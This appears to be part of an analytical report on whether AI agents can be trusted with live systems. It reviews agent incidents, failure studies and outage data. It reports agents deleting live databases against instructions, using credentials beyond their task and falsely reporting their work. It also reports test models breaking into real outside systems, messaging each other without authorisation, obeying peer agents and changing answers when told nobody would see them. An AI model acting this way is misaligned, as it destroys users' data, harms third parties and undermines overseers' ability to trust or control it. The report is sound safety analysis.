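Apologies written by the Replit and PocketOS agents appeared in headlines. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the rules it had broken.

These statements are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. An upset user who asks a model to explain itself will often get an apology with plausible reasons. The model can also list the rules it broke because those rules are in the text it is reading. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, so there is little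 reason to trust its claim about panic, which he couldn't check.

The commands, permissions and written rules are much better evidence. They show that the PocketOS agent used a token meant for another purpose and that its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless requested, but they don't show that it mistook the live volume for a test one.

### Four barriers compared

The table estimates whether each of four barriers would have prevented the deletion or interruption.

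| Barrier | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower credentials | Yes, with separate databases | Yes | Yes, if they limited operations |
| Separate backups | No, but a backup allowed recovery | No | No, but a backup allowed recovery |
| Confirmation by a person, enforced by software | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Human operator in place of the agent | Probably | Unclear | Probably |

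Narrower credentials work best, but it matters how they are narrowed. Replit first had to separate its test and live databases, because it is very hard to restrict an agent to test data when the test and live data are the same. At PocketOS, even a token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. Crane wanted the token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment, and might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token that could only change domains could not have deleted it.

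A confirmation step has to be outside the agent's control. Replit's agent and the agent at PocketOS already had written orders to ask first. If software had held the Replit agent's command until a person approved it, Lemkin would almost certainly have refused, since he had just declared a freeze. In the Kiro case, a reviewer who assumed the environment was a test copy might have approved, because deleting and recreating an environment is a normal repair when nobody depends on it.

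Railway fixed the problem by extending the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. With a delay, nobody needs to be watching when the agent acts, as long as someone notices within two days. A delay is harder to use for a repair like Kiro's, where the agent deletes something to rebuild it immediately.

Backups limited the damage in two of the cases but did not prevent it. In both, the customer did not know at first that a usable backup existed. A company that tests its recovery procedure would know, and could start restoring data within minutes. The Cost Explorer problem was an interrupted service, so a spare environment would probably have helped more than another copy of the data.

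The comparison with a human operator is the most speculative. An engineer told eleven times that a freeze is in force will rarely run a command that changes the live database. Few engineers would probably respond to a mismatched credential by searching unrelated files for another one and using it to delete a volume. But people do delete the wrong volume by accident, and Crane's token would have let them do this without a warning. In the Kiro case, nobody outside Amazon knows enough about the original problem to say what an engineer would have done.

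These barriers would have barely hindered Lemkin's and Crane's work, because neither agent needed to change live data. Replit's agent was working during a freeze, and the agent at PocketOS had a task in a test environment. An on-call agent's job, however, is to change the live system. An operator can block it from deleting databases, but it still needs permission for restarts, rollbacks and settings changes, some of which can also cause an outage. Kiro's case is closer to that of an on-call agent, if the employee accurately described an agent resolving a problem.

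### Acting instead of stopping

In all three cases, the agent had more permissions than its task required. The cases differ in how well they support premise 4 of the failure-mode argument, that an agent acts instead of stopping when it faces something beyond its competence.

The PocketOS case best supports the failure-mode argument. The agent had good reason to stop and ask when its credential didn't match, since someone at the company could presumably have supplied the right one. Instead, it found another credential and used it for a deletion nobody had requested. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on this, but they blame different companies' products for the result.

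The Replit case supports the premise somewhat less firmly. The agent made a change without asking, despite an explicit instruction to ask first, but the claim that it was reacting to an apparently empty database comes from the agent's own explanation. The evidence about Kiro's behaviour is a single phrase from unnamed sources. Kiro may have faced a situation it couldn't handle, or it may have carried out a routine rebuild on a system that it wrongly treated as disposable. The Kiro case is much better evidence of excessive permissions.

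In the two better-documented cases, agents did damage after running into ordinary problems, namely a wrong credential and, apparently, an empty query result. Hochstein instead expects trouble when agents meet a complex incident that they can't resolve. If agents respond badly to such common problems, the resulting failures may be less rare than his argument assumes. They are also easier to prevent, because an engineer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete a database might delete it.

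No one had to fight an agent for control, as people do in Hochstein's scenario. The PocketOS deletion was over in seconds, before anyone could have intervened. The closest match to premise 5, that people inherit a harder problem, came when Replit's agent falsely stated that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin might have given up on data that he could restore with a documented feature.

### Security tests that reached real systems

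In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had entered other organisations' live systems during security tests. In such a test, the developer asks a model to break into a prepared target, to measure how dangerous the model could be if misused. The developers had switched off some of the safeguards used in their public products, so they expected attacks, but only against the prepared targets.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the hosting company Hugging Face. It described them as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. In a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents had found an unauthorised way to message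 one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198.

Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was an outside company and probably off limits, but carried on. One of them paused, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, told it to go ahead. Others also recognised that Hugging Face was a real third party, and refused to take part.

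The incidents at Anthropic bear more directly on whether a model can tell a test from reality. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

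The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be an attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

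In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. It revised this view on September 9, after a longer investigation that also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model said it believed.

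The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make the signs of a real internet clearer, then let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the results of individual actions without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Even the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

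The investigation gives another reason to distrust confessions. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Telling an agent that it is working in a test copy can be risky if the copy isn't properly isolated, because the agent may discount evidence to the contrary. A similar mistake may have led an agent working in a test environment at PocketOS to delete a live volume, but the only evidence for that cause is the agent's own explanation. Someone with the full record could test it by rerunning the agent from just before the deletion, with the volume clearly labelled as live. Separating test and live systems with credentials and network controls is safer than relying on the agent to notice the difference.

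The security tests are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary agent would behave like this, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

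Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model again took unauthorised actions.

Monitoring would have caught much of this. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But one of OpenAI's teams had already seen unauthorised internet access in late May, and the people who led the security response in early July didn't understand its significance. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

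Both companies' accounts also describe agents that lacked a good way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. OpenAI is now expanding its training to reward models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely or asking for clarification. Tane's proposal depends on an on-call agent doing the same.

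## Large collections of coding-agent failures

The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS cases can't show whether such failures are typical, so researchers have also collected hundreds or thousands of failures. Most of the largest collections cover coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer who is usually there to notice mistakes. An on-call agent may have nobody watching, but it can run on the same language models and use many of the same tools.

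### Failures that users reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 issues, which are problem reports that users post publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issues came from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. They looked for unintended harm during ordinary work, and discarded installation errors and bugs without wider effects.

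They graded each failure from 1 to 5. Level 1 is a trivial style issue, and level 2 makes code harder to maintain. Level 3 is damage that nobody notices at first, such as disabling a security check so that a test passes. Level 4 ("high") is severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and level 5 ("critical") is immediate and irreversible. They rated 176 failures high and 150 critical, which together make up about 60% of all the failures.

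A failure can be rated "critical" on this scale without involving a critical system. In one level 5 case, an agent set up an expensive database for 35 megabytes of data, and six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

One report can describe several types of failure, so the counts overlap. In 221 reports (40.4%), the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 134 (24.5%), it destroyed data, code or system files without permission, and in 100 (18.3%) it got around an access restriction. In 86 (15.7%), it claimed to have done something it hadn't. Al Hasan and Biswas call these false claims "deception", without claiming that the agent intended to deceive.

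One developer's report covers several of these types. The developer told an agent to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change. It also added a software library without checking that the library would work on that service. The live system crashed, and the developer needed an emergency rollback.

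A case can also have more than one consequence. Failures degraded a system in 411 cases, lost data in 170, breached security in 101 and cost money in 48.

Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them, but the task counts don't establish it. Developers may ask agents to fix bugs more often than to do anything else, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate how often each kind of task fails. They can compare severity among the reported failures, and about two-thirds of those in bug fixing and in setup were high or critical, while over half of those in documentation were milder.

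They also conclude that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely", which would support premise 4 of the failure-mode argument, that an agent acts instead of stopping. In many of the bug-fixing reports, an agent that couldn't solve the problem made unauthorised changes or claimed success. But when an agent stops and asks for help, its user has no safety failure to report. The 547 cases show that agents sometimes act when they should stop, but they can't show that stopping is rare, because they leave out the agents that stopped.

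### Failures that developers corrected as they worked

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Because it used records of the sessions rather than bug reports, it could include small problems that few people bother to report. Most sessions came from developers who had published their conversations with an agent alongside their code, and the rest came from developers who had agreed to public logging.

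The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted "misalignment episodes", in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the model rejected almost half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The percentages in the table are shares of the 16,118 episodes, not of the sessions. They add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories.

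| Category | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misstated the status of its own work | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.82% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the state of the system | 11.56% |
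| Overreach | Did more than the developer had asked for | 10.20% |
| Operational execution error | Issued a faulty command or used a tool wrongly | 2.87% |

Overreach accounts for about 1,640 episodes. In one, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format instead of answering. The roughly 460 execution errors include wrong file paths and commands written for a different operating system.

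The logs show how an episode was resolved in only 1,504 cases. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, or about 45 cases.

Tang and colleagues also report that agents corrected 20.21% of execution errors themselves, and that developers took over in 13.33% of overreach episodes. These must be percentages of resolved episodes only. As percentages of all episodes, they would imply over 90 self-corrected execution errors, twice the number of self-corrections in the whole study, and about 219 developer takeovers, compared with about 83 in the whole study. Because they are based on fewer episodes, the percentages are much less precise than they look. The difference between the two categories is still plausible, since a faulty command usually produces an error message that the agent can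 read, but no such message appears when an agent does more than its task.

The study's definition also makes self-correction look rarer than it is. An episode counts only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, so the study leaves out mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained.

Most episodes did little damage. In 90.50%, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent's configuration changes replaced the store of user accounts, destroying existing users' data. Its later changes would have deleted the store again. The developer told it to stop making changes and only plan a recovery. This resembles Hochstein's scenario on a small scale, because a person had to stop an agent whose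 further attempts threatened to repeat the damage.

The count of 11 is uncertain. When two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, GPT-5.4's severity rating matched their final one only 64% of the time. Tang and colleagues also reanalysed 500 sessions with another model, but report only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. A share below 2% could still be more than 20 times higher than 0.07%. Severe damage was uncommon in these sessions either way, but the data don't establish the exact rate.

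Developers were also watching the agents, and their corrections probably stopped some mistakes before they did damage. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents work for longer without supervision. Of the damaging episodes, 7.82% affected systems outside the project in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, compared with 1.60% in code-editor sessions. The two groups also used different agents, so delegation alone may not explain the difference.

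### How the source shapes the picture

About 27% of the failures in the GitHub reports were critical, while only 0.07% of the episodes in the session logs caused damage that was hard to reverse. The difference between the two severity scales can hardly explain a roughly 400-fold gap. A more likely explanation is that people report severe failures at a much higher rate than mild ones. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, ten of them severe. If users report half of the severe failures and one in 300 of the others, there will be about five severe reports and three mild ones, so over 60% of the reports will be severe even though only 1% of the failures were.

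The source of a collection also affects which kinds of failure appear in it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built ROGUE-AI, a system that re-creates reported incidents offline to test what caused them. To provide it with incidents, they compiled a catalogue from news stories, company statements and researchers' disclosures. AI agents collected 253 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked each one against the most detailed source available. The checks led to corrections in 76 records, and another two conflicted with their sources. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

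The final catalogue has 199 incidents, 67 of which involve coding agents. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in real use. Researchers demonstrated 89 on real products, 28 came from AI developers' own evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, but in only 10 of the 72 cases of real harm. Treating all 199 as one sample would therefore greatly overstate the role of attackers in real harm. The most common cause of real harm, in 23 cases, was an agent acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or file.

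The catalogue traces 27 incidents to unchecked authority, meaning that an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that people would normally require. Only six of the 27 involved coding agents. But the catalogue used this category only when no other cause fitted. An agent that deletes the wrong database counts under "wrong target", even if narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. The number of incidents that better permissions would have prevented could therefore be much higher than 27.

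*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures reported in research papers with those reported on GitHub and finds a similar effect. Problems in carrying out actions dominate the GitHub reports, while the papers emphasize other kinds of failure more. According to the study, these differences don't measure how often each kind occurs, because researchers and developers have different reasons for writing about a failure and can observe different parts of an agent's work.

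### Two deletions that nobody counted as incidents

All of these collections include only cases where something went visibly wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case that they would miss. Three developers on one team had turned off the step in which a person approves each of the agent's commands, because it interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for live databases. While helping to find bugs, two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. Both were temporary tables that a developer had recently made and planned to rebuild. A later review found that the deletions were authorised and had lost no data, and the company didn't treat them as incidents.

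The company was right by the usual standards, since the agents had done what the developers wanted. But no check outside the agents could distinguish a temporary table from one full of customer records, so an agent that chose the wrong table could have destroyed the data with the same permissions. Incident records would not show this danger until it caused a loss. They would also leave out actual near misses, such as an agent preparing to delete the wrong table and then changing course.

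Salomon and colleagues propose recording the dangerous arrangement itself, in this case an agent that can run commands without approval and has access to live databases. The record would stay open until someone removed the danger or formally accepted the risk. Here, the company could give agents read-only access by default and require separate approval before any deletion from a live database. It would then test that unapproved deletions are blocked, instead of waiting for another one.

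This is one anonymised case from a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, and the underlying records are confidential. It shows that such events can go uncounted, but not how often. Leaving them out biases the evidence in both directions. The two deletions were warnings about the team's permissions, but the agents also did both tasks correctly, and a collection of failures omits correctly done tasks.

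### The missing denominator

An engineer designing a guard can learn a lot from these collections without knowing how common the failures are, because one credible report shows that a kind of failure is possible. For each of the 134 reports of destructive operations, the engineer can ask whether the guard would have refused the command.

The collections are less reliable about why agents fail. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 of their 547 failures to agents giving too little weight to the user's instructions, but they had to infer this from public reports, which rarely include a full record of what the agent did. Tang and colleagues had access to the conversations but still couldn't determine the cause of about 27% of their episodes.

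Deciding whether to trust an agent with a live system requires a rate, and a rate needs a denominator. If users report a fraction s of all failures, and R reports come from N agent actions, the failure rate per action is

R / (s × N)

R is 547 in Al Hasan and Biswas, but nobody knows s or N. The table shows what 547 reports would imply under different assumptions.

| Share of failures reported | Over one million actions | Over one billion actions |
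|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 failure in about 1,800 actions | 1 in about 1.8 million |
| One in 100 | 1 in about 18 | 1 in about 18,000 |

The highest of these rates is 100,000 times the lowest. They range from one failure in 18 actions, which would make an agent useless, to one in 1.8 million, which might make it safer than an engineer.

One million actions is certainly too low. Anthropic analysed a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a separate set of 6,000 sessions that Tang and colleagues cite, agents used their tools about 59 times per session. At that rate, Anthropic's sample alone would contain about 24 million actions, and it covers only part of the use of one product. This makes the right-hand column more realistic, but it doesn't help estimate s. Dividing the 547 failures by the 16,586 issues doesn't help either, because the result,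 3.3%, is a share of the posts on the coding tools' pages, and successful sessions rarely lead to a post.

A trend in failure counts can also be misleading without a denominator. In the GitHub reports, monthly failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and stayed near or above that level for the rest of the year. In the session logs, episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Both can be true if agents became more reliable while many more people used them. But even the falling rate is hard to interpret, because the later months contain more command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message.

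The session study comes closest to providing a rate. If the 11 severe episodes happened in different sessions, about one session in 1,900 had one, or very roughly one in 110,000 actions at 59 actions per session. That rate applies to volunteers who published their work and could step in, and it leaves out damage that nobody mentioned in the conversation. In experiments such as AgentS4D, researchers know exactly how many runs there were, but they also planted a hazard in every run.

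None of these collections includes people doing the same work for comparison. Developers also ignore instructions, delete the wrong files and run up cloud bills, but they seldom post a public bug report about themselves or a colleague. A fair comparison would give agents and engineers similar tasks and the same permissions, log every command from both, and apply one definition of harm. It would also count harmless commands, including deletions like the two that Salomon and colleagues describe.

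## How often software written with AI fails in use

A failure rate is easier to calculate when AI writes a program and people release it, because software teams already count their releases and know which ones went wrong. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a fault and have to be fixed or reversed. It applies only to mediated control, and a high rate would weaken Rivelli's case that mediated control is safer than direct control.

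### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic sells Claude and so benefits from reporting high figures. A company that builds AI also probably uses it to write much more of its code than a typical bank or hospital does.

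Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google are planning operations work around a projected fourfold increase in the speed of development. They write that engineering organisations aim to quadruple their number of code changes, and they consider increases of up to tenfold when discussing code review. They don't report how much Google's output has grown so far. They also give no fault rates for AI-written code, although Google presumably has the records to calculate them.

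### Faults per change and total faults

The number of failures that reach users is the number of releases multiplied by the change failure rate. A team that makes 100 releases a month with a rate of 10% has 10 failures a month. If AI lets it make 400 releases a month and the rate halves to 5%, it has 20, so users and on-call engineers face twice as many failures. To keep the total at 10, the team would have to cut the rate to 2.5%, or to about 0.2% if it made 45 times its original number of releases.

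Faster repair can make up for some of this. If the team also cuts the average failure from 60 minutes to 30, users lose the same ten hours a month as before. If it doesn't, failures will also overlap more often. If each failure lasts an hour and starts at a random time in a 720-hour month, any two have about a 2/720 chance of overlapping. Ten failures form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so overlaps go from about one every eight months to about one every two. Overlapping failures are harder to diagnose because the symptoms of one can hide the other.

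Some of the additional releases will fix old faults or add features that users want. The owner of a shopping site might accept twice as many failures in exchange for four times as many improvements, but the owner of a system that can injure people has much less reason to do so.

### What outcome studies have found

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how their teams work and how their releases turn out. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed of delivery and a 7.2% fall in stability. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work. This time, heavier use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability, which DORA measures by the share of releases that fail (the change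 failure rate) and the share that are unplanned repairs. If a team releases more often and a larger share of its releases fail, its total number of failures rises.

Respondents estimate these figures themselves, and the survey can't show that AI caused the difference. For example, teams under pressure to deliver quickly might both adopt AI and skip tests. Google's commercial interest probably doesn't explain the result, because Google sells AI coding tools and has little to gain from linking them to instability.

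*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) came closer to a causal estimate. It compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with about 1,400 similar projects that hadn't, using a method called difference-in-differences. If warnings rise by 25 in the adopting projects and by 10 in the others over the same months, the method attributes the difference of 15 to Cursor. This removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, but not of something that changed only for the adopters, such as a burst of enthusiasm for the project.

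In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Warnings from static analysis, which searches code for likely defects without running it, rose by about 30%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 40%. Both increases lasted and, according to estimates by He and colleagues, later slowed the projects down.

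A warning isn't a failure, and many warnings never affect a user. A larger program also usually produces more warnings, so the 30% rise doesn't mean that each line of code got worse. But maintainers have to deal with the whole program, and it contained more suspect code than before.

Cortex, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has counted failures more directly. Its 2026 benchmark report, *Engineering in the Age of AI*, found that pull requests, the sets of changes developers submit for review, rose by 20% per author in a year. Incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%, and the change failure rate rose by around 30%. The first two figures imply about 48% more incidents per author (1.20 × 1.235 ≈ 1.48). Cortex benefits when managers worry about quality, and its report has no comparison group like the one in the Cursor study, so it can't separate the effect of AI from everything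 else that changed that year.

All these results point towards more total failures, but they mostly describe tools that are now obsolete. Current models write much better code than the ones these developers used in 2024 and 2025, and may well introduce fewer faults per change. These studies are too old to show whether the fault rate has fallen fast enough to offset the growth in the number of changes.

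### Less time to review, more to reverse

A higher volume of changes also weakens the usual safeguards. Suppose a reviewer has 200 minutes a day, which allows 20 minutes for each of 10 changes but only five for each of 40. If 20 minutes is enough to catch half of the faulty changes and five minutes is enough to catch a fifth, the share that gets through rises from 50% to 80%. With four times as many changes, 6.4 times as many faulty ones reach users, even if the AI makes mistakes no more often than the people it replaced. If reviewers approved changes without reading them, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues fear, they would catch none of the faulty ones.

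Rollbacks also become riskier as teams make more changes a day. A rollback removes the faulty change and every later one, which may include a repair to another fault or a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "intervening pull request problem". If a team makes 10 changes a day and discovers a fault after half a day, a rollback removes about five later changes. At 40 changes a day, it removes about 20. If one change in 20 is an essential fix, the chance of removing at least one such fix rises from 23% to 64%.

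This also matters for AI on call. A rollback normally requires little diagnosis, but an agent that must first work out which later fixes the rollback would undo needs to understand much more about the system.

### Proposed remedies

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to approve a detailed specification before the AI writes any code, instead of reviewing every line. This saves time but relies more on the specification, which is the weak point even of formally proved programs.

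They also want one agent to write the code and another, isolated from the first, to write the tests or review the result. Suppose a developer asks for a program that deletes accounts "inactive for a year", and the agent counts only purchases as activity. If the same agent writes the tests, it will probably make the same assumption, and the program will pass. An agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning is more likely to notice that people also log in without buying anything. But two agents running on the same model may still misread the request in the same way.

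Another remedy is gradual release, in which a new version first serves a small share of users while monitoring programs look for trouble. The usual waiting periods are too long when changes arrive quickly. If each version needs two hours of observation by itself, a team can release at most 12 versions a day. A team with 48 changes a day has to put four in each release, making it harder to tell which change caused a fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose automated checks sensitive enough to judge a release much faster. Faster checks will still miss faults that appear only after days of use or under unusual load.

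Feature flags avoid the rollback problem more directly. A flag is a switch that turns off one feature in a running program, so engineers can disable the faulty code and keep the later fixes. But 20 independent flags allow over a million combinations, and no team will test them all. AI can also write a patch for the fault while the system stays on the newest version, which engineers call fixing forward. The patch is new code released in a hurry, so it needs the same checks as the code that failed.

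These are sensible proposals, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no measurements of how many failures they prevent.

### The outages of November 12–17, 2026

Nine large organisations had outages that made the news within a week, and many people suspected that AI had caused them. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects what each organisation had said about the cause. The table combines that list with later reports.

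| Organisation | Date | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | November 12 | An old software defect disabled servers when traffic rose and capacity was low |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | A new router flooded the network |
| Workday | November 13 | Its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to live databases |
| Anthropic | November 13 | No details of the cause |
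| United Airlines | November 16 | A technology problem, without details |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug in hardware on its own premises |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | Patches to the programming language PHP |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| Marriott | November 17 | No details of the cause |

Microsoft has given the most detailed explanation of its outage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the company traced it to a defect in a July update for its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. The defect made parts of a Windows process compete for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had load-tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores,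 so the update passed. It then ran for over three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the load. In its preliminary report, the company had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated issue from the day before.

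When one server stopped responding, automation sent its traffic to healthy ones, which then failed in the same way. At the worst point, within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Waiting traffic overwhelmed them again whenever they restarted, and Microsoft hadn't designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the email service was down for nearly a day.

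The outage is a hard test of the remedies above because Microsoft couldn't use its tools for rollback, gradual release and feature flags to quickly remove a change that was several months old. Engineers had to fix forward, writing an update that restored the earlier behaviour. In its published explanations, Microsoft doesn't attribute the July code to AI, so the outage can't be counted as evidence for or against AI-written software.

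The FAA's trouble began the next day, soon after a new router went into service in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of an upgrade to the agency's ageing network. The router sent about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded older equipment. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* that controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic noticed intermittent radar and communications signals, at times on both the main and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures nationwide, and airlines cancelled over 12,000 flights.

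L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, says two types of router were incompatible and has asked the manufacturer to change its software. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on December 1 that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation". He said a fault in the main fibre-optic line had kept the router from configuring itself, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Neither account involves AI. The contractor has an interest in blaming the equipment, but both accounts could be right if the failed configuration exposed the incompatibility.

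### Were rushed patches responsible?

The more serious suspicion was that patches had contributed to the outages. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and companies rush to fix the flaws before attackers can use them. In Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner links badly installed patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Forlini and Hochstein both mention a report in the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, though his company sells protection against the attacks that the patches are meant to prevent.

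Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is fixed. He expects the number of updates to fall once companies have repaired the underlying problems.

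The NSA is the clearest case. In October, it had urged users to install critical PHP patches. Its internal network later had problems for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that some systems didn't restart as expected after patching. His explanation doesn't establish that AI found the patched flaws or that anyone skipped a test.

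The evidence is much weaker elsewhere. Hochstein notes that, of the nine outages, only the NSA's has explicit reporting of work on security flaws. Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that organisations attributed most of the outages to patching, but her explanations for the Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan Chase outages don't include it. A patch could have introduced JPMorgan's bug, and Apple's internal update could have been a patch, but neither company is known to have said so. A July update that ran for three months is a poor example of a rushed patch, and the FAA was replacing old equipment.

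Statements from government officials added to the confusion. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, suggested on television that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that two days later he told a House committee he was 98% confident foreign adversaries weren't responsible. At the same hearing, Clayton said the rate of patching and upgrading was rising, but *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) quotes him as calling the events "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Clayton's two statements are compatible if more maintenance makes outages more common in general, but they don't identify a shared cause for these nine.

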